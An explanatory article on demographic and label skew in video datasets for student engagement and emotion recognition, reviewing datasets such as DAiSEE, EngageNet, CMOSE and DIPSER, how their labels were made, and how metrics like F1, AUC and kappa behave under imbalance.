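# Demographic and label skew in video datasets for engagement and emotion recognition

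## What does a video engagement classifier do, and what is skew?

A video engagement classifier is a program that takes a short recording of a person, usually a student in front of a screen, and estimates how involved that person is in the task. Most classifiers return one of a few levels, from "not engaged" to "highly engaged". Some also rate boredom, confusion and frustration, which researchers group with engagement as affective states, or states of feeling. A related technique, facial expression recognition, assigns an emotion label such as "happy" or "angry" to an image or video of a face. Developers hope that engagement estimates will give online teachers feedback on their audience, let tutoring software change its pace when a student loses focus, and show where viewers of a recorded lecture lose interest.

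Developers train the classifier on short video clips that people have labelled, rather than writing rules for what engagement looks like. The collections of labelled clips are small and skewed, meaning that some kinds of people, places and labels appear in them far more often than others.

### What engagement is, and what a camera records

Education researchers commonly divide engagement into three parts, following *School Engagement* (Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris, 2004), which drew the division from earlier studies. Behavioural engagement is participation, such as following the rules, staying on task and asking questions. Emotional engagement covers a student's reactions to teachers, classmates and schoolwork, including interest, boredom and anxiety. Cognitive engagement is the willingness to put in the thought that difficult ideas and skills require. A student who finishes every exercise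 but dislikes them all has high behavioural and low emotional engagement.

The parts of engagement overlap. Fredricks and colleagues point out that "effort" appears in definitions of both behavioural and cognitive engagement, and they want to separate the effort of getting work done from the effort of understanding it. That distinction is hard to make from webcam video, because a student copying out an answer and a student working one out may sit in the same position with the same expression.

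Booth, Bosch and D'Mello (2023), in *Engagement Detection and Its Applications in Learning*, treat engagement as a latent construct, meaning it can't be observed directly and has to be inferred. They also write it as a function of the component in question, the task context and the timescale. A ten-second clip of a face fixes the timescale at a few seconds and usually leaves out the context, because the camera points at the student, not the lesson. Leng, Eyal and colleagues (2026) note in *EduGage* that learners may look attentive while their minds wander, or show almost no outward sign of engagement while they work through hard material.

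Most video datasets therefore record only perceived engagement, meaning how engaged a person looks to an observer. The term comes from *The Faces of Engagement*, by Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues. They argue that teachers already adjust their lessons to how engaged a class looks, so a machine that reproduces the teacher's impression could be useful even if the impression is sometimes wrong. They turned off the sound, told their labellers to judge how engaged the student *appeared* to be, and discouraged guesses about the student's state of mind. Under this rule, a student caught mid-blink in a still image got the lowest rating.

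Labels also depend on what the observer thinks the task involves. The students in that project were playing training games on an iPad, and the labellers had instructions to count any look around the room, or at the experimenter, as disengagement. One student turned his head for several seconds to listen to the experimenter. A labeller judged him off task frame by frame, but rated him highly engaged when watching the whole clip.

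### One clip, step by step

Suppose a ten-second clip shows a student watching a recorded lecture on a laptop. The student looks off to one side for three seconds, then turns back. At thirty frames a second, the clip contains 300 still images, and most systems use only some of them. One recent system, PriorNet (Vedernikov, 2026), takes sixteen frames at even intervals, so four or five of them show the student looking away.

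A face detector then draws a box around the face, and the program crops the image to the box and resizes it to a standard size, 224 by 224 pixels in PriorNet. Many systems also locate landmarks, a few dozen fixed points around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. If the student has turned too far or the room is dark, the detector may find no face. Whitehill and colleagues discarded such images. Vedernikov keeps the frame's place in the sequence and fills it with a blank, reasoning that a missing face may mean the student has turned away, though it may equally mean bad light. This choice matters for skew because a detector that misses some people's faces more often than others' gives the rest of the system less information about those people.

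Next the program turns each face into numbers, called features. Some features measure things a human observer could name. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version of OpenFace, a free toolkit that estimates the direction of each eye's gaze and the activity of individual facial muscle movements, known as action units, such as a raised inner brow. It also assigns the face one of eight emotions. An earlier version estimates head pose as well, meaning where the head is and how far it has turned or tilted. *Do I Have Your Attention* (Singh, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) introduces the EngageNet dataset and classifiers that use this earlier version. Singh and colleagues slid a window along each clip and took the mean and standard deviation of each measurement inside it. This gave 98 numbers per window: 16 for gaze, 12 for head pose and 70 for action units. For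 the student in the example, the gaze and head-pose numbers would change sharply when the student looked aside.

The other way is to pass the cropped face through a pretrained network, a large neural network already trained on a different, much bigger collection of images or videos. It outputs a long list of numbers that together capture a good deal about the picture, though the individual numbers have no meaning. *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses a general image network for this, while Vedernikov uses one pretrained on face video, freezes it, and trains less than one per cent of its parameters on engagement data. Pretraining helps a classifier learn more from a small dataset, but it also brings in a second collection of people, with its own skews, which the developer of the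 engagement classifier did not choose.

The system then combines its series of measurements into a single prediction. The simplest method is to score each frame and average the scores, but the average is the same whether the student looked away at the start or at the end. Recurrent networks preserve the order by processing the moments in sequence and updating a running summary. Transformers, which are now common, compare every moment with every other. Fragkiadakis and colleagues use ten one-second observations to estimate attention during the last one, so their system can produce a new estimate every second.

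The last layer of a typical classifier outputs a probability for each of four levels, and the program reports the level with the highest probability. For the example clip, these might be 0.05 for "not engaged", 0.15 for "barely engaged", 0.45 for "engaged" and 0.35 for "highly engaged", so the program reports "engaged". In EngageNet, people at the lowest level often glance away and seem uninterested, those at the second fidget or hardly open their eyes, those at the third appear to like the content, and those at the top keep their attention fixed on the screen. Four levels are common partly because an even number leaves no middle option. Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *DAiSEE*, the paper behind the most used public dataset, left out a neutral level so that labellers would have to commit themselves. Some systems instead predict a score on a continuous scale, and their developers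 report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and labelled scores.

A newer approach requires no training on engagement labels. The user gives a picture of the student to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text, and asks for a rating. One prompt in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) tells the model to act as an educational observer and give a number from 0, for a student who looks away or yawns, to 3, for one who leans forward and seems curious. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) breaks the judgement into questions about gaze, expression and posture, such as whether the student fidgets or barely opens their eyes. These are close to the definitions that EngageNet's human labellers used, and the target is still how engaged the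 student looks.

### Labels, training and testing

During training, the program adjusts its internal weights to raise the probability it assigns to the label that people gave the clip. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If labellers marked the example clip "engaged", which had a probability of 0.45, the penalty is about 0.8. If they marked it "not engaged", which had a probability of 0.05, the penalty is about 3.0. The calculation doesn't use the student's actual state, so training fits the weights to mistaken or prejudiced labels just as it does to correct ones.

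Labels usually come from several observers per clip. Singh and colleagues took the majority vote of three observers and called in another expert when all three disagreed. Other datasets use students' own ratings. Leng and colleagues had learners rate how hard it had been to pay attention over the preceding minute, which they describe as narrower than engagement. A classifier trained on observers' labels would estimate a different quantity from one trained on students' own ratings, even if both were trained on the same faces.

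Developers test a classifier on clips that they kept out of training. Holding back random clips is not enough, because one person may contribute dozens with the same face, chair and curtains, and a network that has memorised the curtains can score very well on the remaining clips from that room. A subject-independent split prevents this by putting all of a person's clips in the same set. EngageNet, for example, has 90 people for training, 11 for tuning and 26 for the final test. Where data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, rotating the groups so that each person is in the test set once. Both methods show how the classifier performs on new people, provided they resemble the people in the dataset and sit in similar rooms. Both also leave few individuals to judge by. EngageNet's test set has 2,257 clips, but any group that made up a third of its participants would consist of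 eight or nine people.

The scores researchers report from such tests respond very differently to a rare label. Accuracy is the share of clips that the classifier gets right. F1 is calculated for one label at a time. It is the harmonic mean of precision (what share of the clips the classifier gave that label should have it) and recall (what share of the clips that should have it the classifier found), so it stays low if either is low. For example, labellers might mark 50 of 1,000 test clips as disengaged. Classifier A calls every clip engaged. Classifier B flags 60 clips as disengaged and is right about 30 of them.

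| Invented example | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged clips found, out of 50 | 0 | 30 |
| False alarms | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| F1 for "disengaged" | 0 | 0.55 |
| F1, both labels counted equally (macro F1) | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| F1, labels weighted by frequency (weighted F1) | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the two classifiers, though A is useless for finding students who need help. Developers often choose weighted F1 because their labels are uneven, but it distinguishes the classifiers only slightly better, since the most common label dominates the score.

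AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen disengaged clip a higher disengagement score than a randomly chosen engaged one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. AUC is attractive because its expected value does not depend on how rare the label is. But it measures only the ordering, so someone still has to choose the score above which the system raises an alert. If a classifier ranked clips perfectly within each gender but gave all the men's clips higher scores than the women's, the AUC for each group would be 1, and a single cut-off could still flag attentive men or miss inattentive women.

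### Four kinds of skew

Demographic skew means that some groups supply far more of the data than others. For example, a university might record 100 students, 80 of whom are men. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) call this skew representational bias in *Biased Heritage*. Label skew, or class imbalance, means that some labels are far more common than others, as it would be if observers marked 950 of the university's 1,000 clips as engaged and 50 as disengaged.

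Group-label skew means that a label is more common for one group than for another within the dataset, for example when observers give the top level to 60 per cent of the clips of women and 40 per cent of the clips of men. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call it stereotypical bias. Recruiting equal numbers of women and men would not remove it, and a dataset with very few women can be free of it. It may come from the observers or from a real difference in base rates (how often the state occurs in each group), and it is impossible to tell which from the percentages alone.

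Setting skew means that most of the data come from one kind of place, task or camera position. For example, every clip might show one student, alone, facing a laptop during a recorded lecture. A lowered gaze may well go with low engagement in such data, but in a classroom it may mean that the student is taking notes.

The skews do more harm together than any one of them suggests. Suppose the university's 1,000 clips include 800 of men and 200 of women, and 5 per cent of each group's clips are labelled disengaged, which makes 40 clips of men and 10 of women. A classifier that misses every disengaged woman but makes no other mistakes is 99 per cent accurate. Splitting the result by gender gives 100 per cent for men and 95 per cent for women, which still hides most of the failure. It becomes clear only when someone counts errors by gender and label together, and the evidence is then only ten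 clips, perhaps from two or three people.

Fragkiadakis and colleagues warn that average scores can hide such differences, and they report the worst-group error, the error rate for the group on which a model does worst, alongside the average. The harm depends on the direction of the error. In *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model*, Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025) expect teachers to grow frustrated with classes where a group is large if the software underrates that group, and to not step in when its members need help if the software overrates it.

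## Who appears in the datasets, and where were they filmed?

Counting errors by group requires knowing who is in the data, and the developers of engagement datasets have recorded this unevenly. Khan, Abedi and Colella (2022), in *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement in Virtual Learning*, reviewed thirty datasets of people learning at a computer. They tabulated participants' sex and age but not their ethnicity, although they recommend that developers consider ethnicity and the subject each student is studying. Only a few of the thirty datasets were open to other researchers. The three public datasets they name contain about 244 people in total, so the same few people appear in many studies.

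One of the three is EngageWild, a set of recordings about five minutes long that Kaur, Mustafa and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Prediction and Localization of Student Engagement in the Wild*. The yearly Emotion Recognition in the Wild (EmotiW) competition used the same recordings, so a classifier that does well on both "EngageWild" and "EmotiW" has passed only one test. *Engagement Detection with Multi-Task Training in E-Learning Environments* (Copur, Nakip and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2020 competition data as 195 videos of 78 people, with the same gender split and ages as in EngageWild.

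The other datasets are more varied. *CMOSE* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) consists of clips from online classes on giving presentations. *Unveiling Learner Dynamics* (Anand, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents ECLIPSE, a collection of still images of students watching online lectures. Boston University's *Video-based Student Engagement Measurement Datasets* show students solving problems in MathSpring, a maths tutoring program. *DIPSER* (Marquez-Carpintero, Suescun-Ferrandiz and colleagues, 2025) was filmed in classes at the University of Alicante in Spain. *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-enabled Classrooms* (Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues, 2016) studies American school pupils playing a physics game.

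In the table, a dash marks a detail missing from the developers' description of their participants. "Probably" marks a country inferred from the authors' institutions.

| Dataset | People | Gender | Age | Ethnicity | Country | Task | Camera and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad recordings, Whitehill and colleagues | 34 | 25 women, 9 men | Undergraduates | 26 African-American, 8 Asian-American or Caucasian-American | US | Logic and memory games | Webcam behind an iPad, private room |
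| DAiSEE, Gupta and colleagues | 112 | 80 men, 32 women | 18–30 | "Asian" | Probably India | One educational and one recreational video | Webcam on a computer; dorm rooms, labs, library |
| Physics game, Bosch and colleagues | 137 | 80 girls, 57 boys | Mostly 13–15 | Observers' impressions only | US | Physics game | Webcam on the monitor, school computer lab |
| EngageWild, Kaur and colleagues | 78 | 53 men, 25 women | 19–27 | — | — | Short educational videos | Webcam or Skype; computer lab, hostel rooms, open ground |
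| MathSpring, Boston University | 54 | — | — | — | US | Maths problems | Webcam in front of the student |
| EngageNet, Singh and colleagues | 127 | 83 men, 44 women | 18–37 | — | Probably India | Three educational videos with questions | Webcam, wherever the participant chose |
| CMOSE, Wu and colleagues | 102 | About 62 women, 40 men | — | "Different races" | — | Presentation training | Video-call recording, one tile per person |
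| ECLIPSE, Anand and colleagues | 250 | — | 17–18 | — | Probably India | Online lectures of 20 to 55 minutes | A still image every 45 seconds |
| DIPSER, Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues | 57 | About 68% female, by software | 13–44, by software | About 95% white, by software | Spain | Nine classroom activities | Camera on each desk, up to six around the room |

Men make up 71 per cent of DAiSEE, 68 per cent of EngageWild and 65 per cent of EngageNet. Women are the majority in the iPad recordings, the physics data, CMOSE and DIPSER. Pooling the datasets to balance the genders would make gender correlate with country, task and camera. In a mixture of DAiSEE and DIPSER, most of the men would be watching videos alone in front of a webcam and most of the women would be sitting in a Spanish classroom. A classifier could not easily separate how women look when engaged from how people look in that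 classroom.

The iPad recordings have this problem within a single dataset. All 26 students at a historically Black college or university in the southern United States were African-American, and none of the eight at a university in California were. The game settings also differed slightly between the two sites, for example in how fast the software dealt the cards. If a classifier's results differ between the two groups, the cause could be the students' appearance, the game settings or the site. With only eight students in one group, the difference could also easily be chance.

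Published gender ratios for DAiSEE differ. Thiering and colleagues give 2.3 men to each woman. Gupta and colleagues report 80 men and 32 women, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, but also give 2.13 to 1 for the cleaned dataset, apparently counting clips instead of people. If so, each woman supplied roughly 90 of the final clips on average and each man about 77. The headcount better shows how many different men and women a classifier was trained on.

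The datasets vary least in age. Nearly everyone in the table is a student, and apart from Bosch's pupils nearly all are at university or of university age. There is very little data on older people. *OPEN* (2025), which introduces a dataset of older patients doing rehabilitation online, describes an earlier collection of twelve healthy women aged 77 to 93, recorded during a single 20-minute session from a retirement home in Italy.

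### How the imbalances arise

Most of this follows from convenience recruitment, in which researchers take the participants who are easiest to reach, usually students on their own campus. For a 2026 dataset, Leng and colleagues advertised through mailing lists and online postings and enrolled 16 students, nine men and seven women. Thirteen of them studied computing. Participants had to be at least 18 with normal or corrected vision, and received $30 for a visit of about 90 minutes, plus $10 if they scored at least 80 per cent on the quizzes. Because the sample leaned towards computing, the researchers chose videos on X-rays, aerospace engineering, environmental science and business to make prior knowledge less likely. The sample is still mostly computing students, and it includes only people who were willing to wear sensors for an hour and a half.

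For *E3Sense* (2026), a study of head-worn sensors, researchers likewise recruited thirty people from a university campus.

Filming an existing class reduces self-selection, but the sample then reflects who takes the course. For DIPSER, Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues filmed three existing groups, two of undergraduates in early childhood education and one of master's students. Classes of trainee nursery teachers are likely to be mostly women wherever they are held, which probably explains DIPSER's gender balance better than who agreed to be filmed does. Gupta and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues do not explain why so many of their participants were men.

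Consent also limits who appears in shared video datasets, because the faces that researchers need also identify the participants. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues removed or anonymised other identifying information in DIPSER but had to leave the faces. Participants in DAiSEE signed a form allowing distribution to other researchers, and Gupta and colleagues deleted the videos of anyone who declined. This is proper practice, but it means that nobody can check whether those who refused were more often women, members of a minority, or people who had been bored and did not want it on record. Consent is harder to obtain for children. Bosch and colleagues illustrated their paper with faces from outside the study for privacy reasons, and such concerns at least partly explain the shortage of shared video of school pupils, even though schools are among the places where developers hope to use the software.

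Equipment also affects who appears in a dataset. Singh and colleagues let EngageNet participants record themselves wherever they were comfortable, so the rooms and lighting vary more than they could in a laboratory. The researchers advised them to use a computer with a good webcam and a steady internet connection, which makes students with an old laptop or a poor connection less likely to appear.

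The choice of task limits what participants do on camera. Someone watching a recorded lecture has little reason to speak, write or turn around. DAiSEE used two videos, EngageNet three, and EngageWild a few short ones, including a five-minute Korean lesson. In the MathSpring recordings, each student had a sheet of paper for notes to the right of the computer, and the researchers put frames in which the student looked at the paper in a separate category. The same sideways glance would have counted as disengagement in the iPad recordings. CMOSE is more varied because people in a presentation class are there to talk, and 2,930 of its 12,193 clips contain speech. DIPSER covers nine activities, from a lecture to a robotics exercise, but all were filmed in one faculty of one university.

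Some students are missing from parts of the data because the software could not find their faces or they left the frame. Bosch and colleagues fixed $30 webcams to the monitors of a school computer room, where up to thirty pupils played at once, talking and moving about. They discarded 34 per cent of their observations because the software could not find the face. Poor light, turned heads, hands in front of faces and quick movements all caused failures, which the researchers attributed to the engaging game and the liveliness of young students. The remaining data therefore overrepresent pupils who sat still. At the University of Alicante, students left the frame of their desk cameras when they leaned over to speak to their neighbours during group work. In CMOSE, the face occupies part of a video-call tile measuring 412 by 234 pixels, far fewer pixels than DAiSEE's high-definition webcam provided.

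Cleaning a dataset after filming can change its balance. Gupta and colleagues started with 12,583 clips, discarded ratings from unreliable labellers, and then dropped every clip with fewer than four ratings left, which removed 28 per cent of the clips. They don't break down the removed clips by gender, but losing a larger share of the men's clips than of the women's could be one reason the ratio of men to women is 2.5 to 1 among people and 2.13 to 1 among clips.

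A few researchers now film in real classrooms. *Attention-Guided Dual-Stream Learning for Group Engagement Recognition* (2026) uses a 2025 dataset of about 6,700 clips, each roughly ten seconds long, which three webcams recorded during ordinary lessons. Each clip has one label for the whole group. This is useful to a teacher who wants to know how the lesson is going, but researchers cannot use it to check whether the software misjudges particular students.

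### Many clips, few people

Papers often give a dataset's size as a number of clips, which is a poor guide to how many kinds of people the dataset includes. DAiSEE's 9,068 clips come from 112 people, an average of 81 clips, or about thirteen and a half minutes, per person. CMOSE has a third more clips than DAiSEE but ten fewer people. PAFE, one of the test datasets in *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, has 1,100 clips of 15 university students. ECLIPSE has the most participants in the table, 250, but only about 40 still images of each.

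Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this situation. If a sample has N observations, with m from each person, then for estimating an average it is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. Here ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's observations are. It is 0 if two clips of the same person are no more alike than clips of strangers, and 1 if they are identical. For DAiSEE, N is 9,068 and m is 81. Nobody has published ρ for the property that matters here, but a modest value of 0.3 would make the clips worth about 360 independent ones, and the 2,900 or so clips of women worth about 100. At ρ = 1 the figures would fall to 112 and 32, the number of people.

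The formula is only a rough guide for a neural network. Extra clips of one student help the network learn how a face changes as the head turns or the light fades, but not how a different student looks when concentrating.

Counting frames exaggerates a dataset's size even more. The part of the MathSpring data with engagement labels has 18,721 frames, one for each second of video, from 19 students. Boston University also offers a version with 1,973 frames, which removes similar frames partly to even out the categories. The test set has three students. A researcher could report accuracy on thousands of frames to a decimal place, but the result would still depend on whether those three students' faces happened to be easy to classify.

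### Demographic labels from software

When developers did not ask participants for demographic information, later researchers who want to compare groups have to guess it, usually with software. MiVOLO estimates age and gender from an image of a person's face and body. DeepFace is an open toolkit whose functions include assigning a face to an ethnic category. FairFace, another common choice, is a classifier trained on photographs that its developers balanced across seven racial groups. All three rely on appearance and on labels that other people attached to other faces, and have no information about how a person identifies.

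DIPSER's published figures for age, gender and ethnicity are software estimates. Because of privacy concerns, Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues used MiVOLO for age and gender and DeepFace for ethnicity instead of official records. Their summary lists 54 participants, while Fragkiadakis and colleagues, who worked with the released files in 2026, count 57.

The two teams also disagree about ethnicity, although both used DeepFace. The original paper reports one class as 79.2 per cent white and 12.5 per cent Latino or Hispanic. Fragkiadakis and colleagues classify about 95 per cent of all the students as white, which leaves about three people of any other ethnicity in the whole dataset, fewer than the original paper's figures imply for that class alone. The original percentages also cannot be simple headcounts, because no group had more than 21 students and the smallest group that could be 79.2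 per cent white has 24 people, 19 of them white. The chart may instead count several guesses per student.

Part of the difference may come from how Fragkiadakis and colleagues combined DeepFace's guesses. DeepFace returns a probability for each ethnic category in every frame. They averaged these over all of a student's frames and assigned the category with the highest average. A student who averaged 0.45 for white, 0.40 for Latino and 0.15 for everything else would be recorded simply as white, and the label would not show how uncertain the guess was. If the software slightly overestimates the probability of white for many students, this rule can make a class look almost entirely white. Fragkiadakis and colleagues sensibly dropped race from their fairness analysis after getting a nearly uniform result, but an artefact of the software may have determined which comparison they could make.

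Estimated ages are doubtful too. In the same class, the software estimated that 13.8 per cent of students were aged 16, though they were at university. Fragkiadakis and colleagues sort students into age bands, one of which runs only from 20 to 22, so an error of two years can put someone in the wrong band.

Human guesses about ethnicity can be just as odd. To compare DIPSER with earlier work, Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues assign each dataset a predominant ethnicity, using categories from an article on the history of classifying people by skull shape. They label DAiSEE "Malay", although they describe its participants as of Indian origin, and they give EmotiW and EngageNet the same label. They label the dataset that Whitehill and colleagues recorded mainly with African-American students "Ethiopian". They call BAUM-1, a collection of emotional expressions, "Caucasian" in their text and "Malay"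 in their table.

Such errors shrink the gap measured in a fairness test more when the minority group is smaller. Suppose 10 of 100 students belong to a minority, and software puts 10 per cent of each group in the wrong category. It labels nine of the ten minority students correctly, but it also labels nine of the 90 majority students as minority, so half of the supposed minority group are majority students. If an engagement classifier errs on 40 per cent of the minority's clips and 20 per cent of the majority's, the measured rates will be about 30 and 20 per cent, which is half the true gap. With 50 students in each group and the same software, the measured gap would be 16 percentage points out of the true 20.

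This calculation assumes that the demographic software's errors are independent of the engagement classifier's. They probably aren't, because a dark room, a turned head or a blurred video tile makes a face harder for both programs to classify. The minority students whom the demographic software classifies correctly may also be easier for the engagement classifier, while those on whom both programs fail would be counted in the wrong group. The measured gap could then be even smaller.

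When the concern is that labellers rate people differently because of how they look, it is right to record gender or ethnicity as an outsider perceives it, because that is closer to the cause than what the student would write on a form. Bosch and colleagues used ethnicity as perceived by human observers and reported this. For most other purposes, asking participants is better and takes little effort. Singh and colleagues collected age and sex from all 127 people in EngageNet, and Leng and colleagues used a short questionnaire before the session and obtained consent to release the data without names.

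## Why are so few clips labelled as disengaged, and how reliable are the labels?

In DAiSEE, 94 per cent of the clips are labelled with one of the top two of four engagement levels. Gupta and colleagues report 4,071 clips at "very high", 4,477 at "high", 459 at "low" and 61 at "very low". Those 61 clips make up about ten minutes of the dataset's 25 hours of video. Other datasets are also skewed towards high engagement, but less strongly.

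| Dataset | What got one label | Lowest level | Second | Third | Highest | Bottom two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAiSEE, Gupta and colleagues | 9,068 ten-second clips | 1% | 5% | 49% | 45% | 6% |
| iPad recordings, African-American students, Whitehill and colleagues | 7,574 still frames | 6% | 10% | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| CMOSE, Wu and colleagues | 12,193 clips of about 14 seconds | 3% | 18% | 69% | 10% | 21% |
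| EngageWild, Kaur and colleagues | 194 five-minute videos | 5% | 27% | 42% | 26% | 32% |

The EngageWild row uses Kaur and colleagues' own counts. Wu and colleagues report different counts for the same dataset, which would put 27 per cent of the videos in the bottom two engagement levels.

The datasets also differ in the share of clips labelled at the highest engagement level, which is 45 per cent in DAiSEE and 10 per cent in CMOSE. The people in CMOSE's presentation class may have been less absorbed than the people watching videos in DAiSEE. Or CMOSE's labellers may have kept the highest level for active behaviour, such as nodding and speaking, which people have little reason to show when watching a recording alone. One team would have to rate clips from both datasets to separate these explanations.

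DAiSEE's confusion and frustration labels are skewed towards the low end of the scale instead, with 66 per cent of clips labelled "very low" for confusion and 77 per cent for frustration. Li (2026), in *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy*, calculated that the most common frustration level has about 79 times as many clips as the rarest, compared with 72 times for engagement. Boredom is more evenly spread, with 2,268 clips at "high" or "very high". Only 520 clips have a low or very low engagement label, so at least 1,748 clips, or 19 per cent of the dataset, must combine high boredom with high engagement. This makes sense if labellers counted students who kept facing the screen as engaged, however bored they looked. Education researchers would describe those students as having high behavioural but low emotional engagement.

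Splitting DAiSEE into training, tuning and test sets leaves even fewer clips of its lowest engagement level, "very low", in each set. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Ordinal Engagement Measurement* (Safa, Abedi and Khan, 2025) lists only four among the 1,784 test clips, so any published result for this level on this test set depends on those four. The paper lists 23 in the tuning set and two in the training set, but the two is probably a typo for 34, which would make the column add up to its stated total and the three sets add up to all 61 "very low" clips.

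### Why the lowest levels are rare

Disengaged clips are probably scarce partly because students are seldom disengaged. Whitehill and colleagues rarely found long spells of disengagement in their videos, which they attribute to the short laboratory session, in which most students are motivated. Their games also had strict time limits, and the trainers had instructions to push students to work faster. Wu and colleagues likewise expect students to be engaged most of the time and to lapse only briefly.

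DAiSEE's participants watched for only 20 minutes. One of the two videos was recreational, and participants could scroll through both, so a bored viewer could skip ahead. Whitehill and colleagues recommend filming real classes over months, where some students are disengaged day after day. Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues partly did this in *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*, recording secondary school classes for a month and a half, with continuous engagement labels for 15 students.

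Knowing that they are being filmed can also change how participants behave, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Gupta and colleagues thought it highly probable in their recordings. They tried to limit it by giving participants no training and setting no conditions, but participants still knew about the camera, and the effect was not measured. Repeated recordings of the same students could give a rough estimate, since people tend to get used to a camera, but about 20 minutes per person leaves little time for that.

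Labellers also contribute to the skew. Whitehill and colleagues compared each labeller's ratings of single frames with the average rating. When a frame's average was at the second level, "nominally engaged", an individual labeller chose the third level, "engaged", 49 per cent of the time and the second only 42 per cent. Similarly, labellers gave "engaged" to 55 per cent of the frames whose average was at the top level. They therefore tended to choose "engaged" for frames on either side of it, rather than avoiding the bottom of the scale in particular. Some of this is bound to occur when one level is much more common than the rest, but disengaged labels are so few to begin with that a larger proportion of them is lost.

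Averaging the ratings has a similar effect. Kaur and colleagues averaged their labellers' scores on a scale from 0 to 3 and rounded to the nearest whole number. If three of five labellers gave a video 0 and the others gave it 1 and 2, the average of 0.6 would round to 1, although most labellers had chosen 0. Whitehill and colleagues also rounded averages, with ties such as 2.5 going up to the more engaged level.

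Filtering probably removes some disengaged students too. Whitehill and colleagues started with 13,584 frames of the African-American students. They discarded 3,788 because the labels differed by more than one level, then another 2,011 because the software found no usable face. Looking away from the screen was one of their examples of the lowest level, so that level was probably more common among the frames without a usable face than among those they kept.

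We can't say how much each cause contributes. Longer recordings would help with short sessions and camera-shyness, while a different labelling procedure would help only with the drift and the rounding.

### How people make the labels

For DAiSEE, Gupta and colleagues recruited 1,690 workers through CrowdFlower, a website for small online tasks, and collected ten ratings per clip. The workers had instructions and examples but were not experts. To find unreliable workers, the researchers asked psychologists to rate 1,157 clips, including at least one rated by each worker. Two teams of three psychologists rated separate clips, and each team agreed on its ratings. The researchers then discarded all ratings from workers whose agreement with the psychologists was below 0.5 on weighted kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

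The rule for excluding workers was severe given how few clips each one rated. Ten ratings for each of 1,157 clips make 11,570 ratings, or about seven per worker, so one odd judgement can decide whether a worker passes. After the exclusions, the median clip had four ratings left.

Gupta and colleagues combined the remaining ratings with the Dawid-Skene method. The method gives each clip a provisional label, uses these labels to estimate how often each worker makes each kind of mistake, and then recalculates the labels with more weight on the reliable workers. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle. A worker who rates everything "high" ends up with very little influence. But the method assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If most of them mistake quiet boredom for attention, it will treat the few who notice the boredom as unreliable.

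The workers' final labels match the psychologists' on 70 per cent of the clips that both groups rated. This probably overstates their accuracy, because the researchers had used the same clips to choose which workers to keep. The researchers also don't break the figure down by level, so we can't tell how many of the 61 "very low" labels are right. In a second check, ten people reviewed 100 labelled clips, and the majority agreed with 84 of the labels. But agreeing with a label is easier than choosing one unaided, and in six of the other 16 cases the disagreement was between opposite ends of the scale.

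Other teams used fewer, better-prepared labellers. Whitehill and colleagues used students of computer science, cognitive science and psychology. At first the labellers pressed keys to move a rating up and down as a video played, but they got used to each filmed student and began to rate the student against his or her own recent behaviour. A student who was always listless could then get the same score as a keen one. The team switched to one rating per frame or clip, with frames from different students mixed together.

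For CMOSE, Wu and colleagues gave seven labellers a list of behaviours that suggest engagement or disengagement. According to the main text, the list came from three experienced teachers, but the supplement refers to two psychology experts who scored 26 behaviours separately. The two experts sometimes disagreed. One gave "speaking" a 6 and the other a 10, and their scores for crossed arms were 4 and 7. Both gave "looking down" a 4, near the bottom of the scores they used.

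Khan and colleagues reviewed thirty datasets and found that very few used a scale that psychologists had validated. Most of the datasets with non-expert or crowd labellers used untrained students or freelancers, and in one case the labellers had no explanation of what "engagement" meant.

### What agreement between labellers shows

Raw agreement is a poor measure when one label dominates. Suppose that two labellers each mark 94 of 100 clips as engaged and 6 as disengaged, at random. They will agree on about 89 clips by luck alone, since 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

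κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the two labellers agreed on 96 clips, kappa would be 0.65. If they had each marked half the clips as disengaged, the same 96 agreements would give a kappa of 0.92. A skewed dataset therefore tends to have a lower kappa than a balanced one with the same number of disagreements.

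For ordered levels, researchers usually use a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. A disagreement between levels 1 and 4 therefore counts nine times as much as one between neighbouring levels.

Whitehill and colleagues report a kappa of 0.96 for telling low from high engagement, but this covers only frames at the lowest and highest levels and leaves out the 56 per cent in between. It shows that labellers rarely confuse the two extremes. For single frames on all four levels, kappa was 0.56. Kappa for distinguishing each level from the rest was 0.63 for the lowest, 0.27 for the second, 0.21 for the third and 0.26 for the highest. Labellers agreed little on the second level, where a teacher might most want a warning because the student is fading but hasn't given up.

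Agreement was also higher for ten-second clips (0.68) than for one-minute clips (0.39), because a student may be alert at the start of a minute and distracted by the end. EngageWild has one label for each five-minute video. Kaur and colleagues ignored any labeller whose kappa fell below 0.4, which makes the labels more consistent but does not make the labelling task easier.

Whitehill and colleagues compared each labeller with the average of the others, which they note usually gives higher agreement than comparing labellers in pairs.

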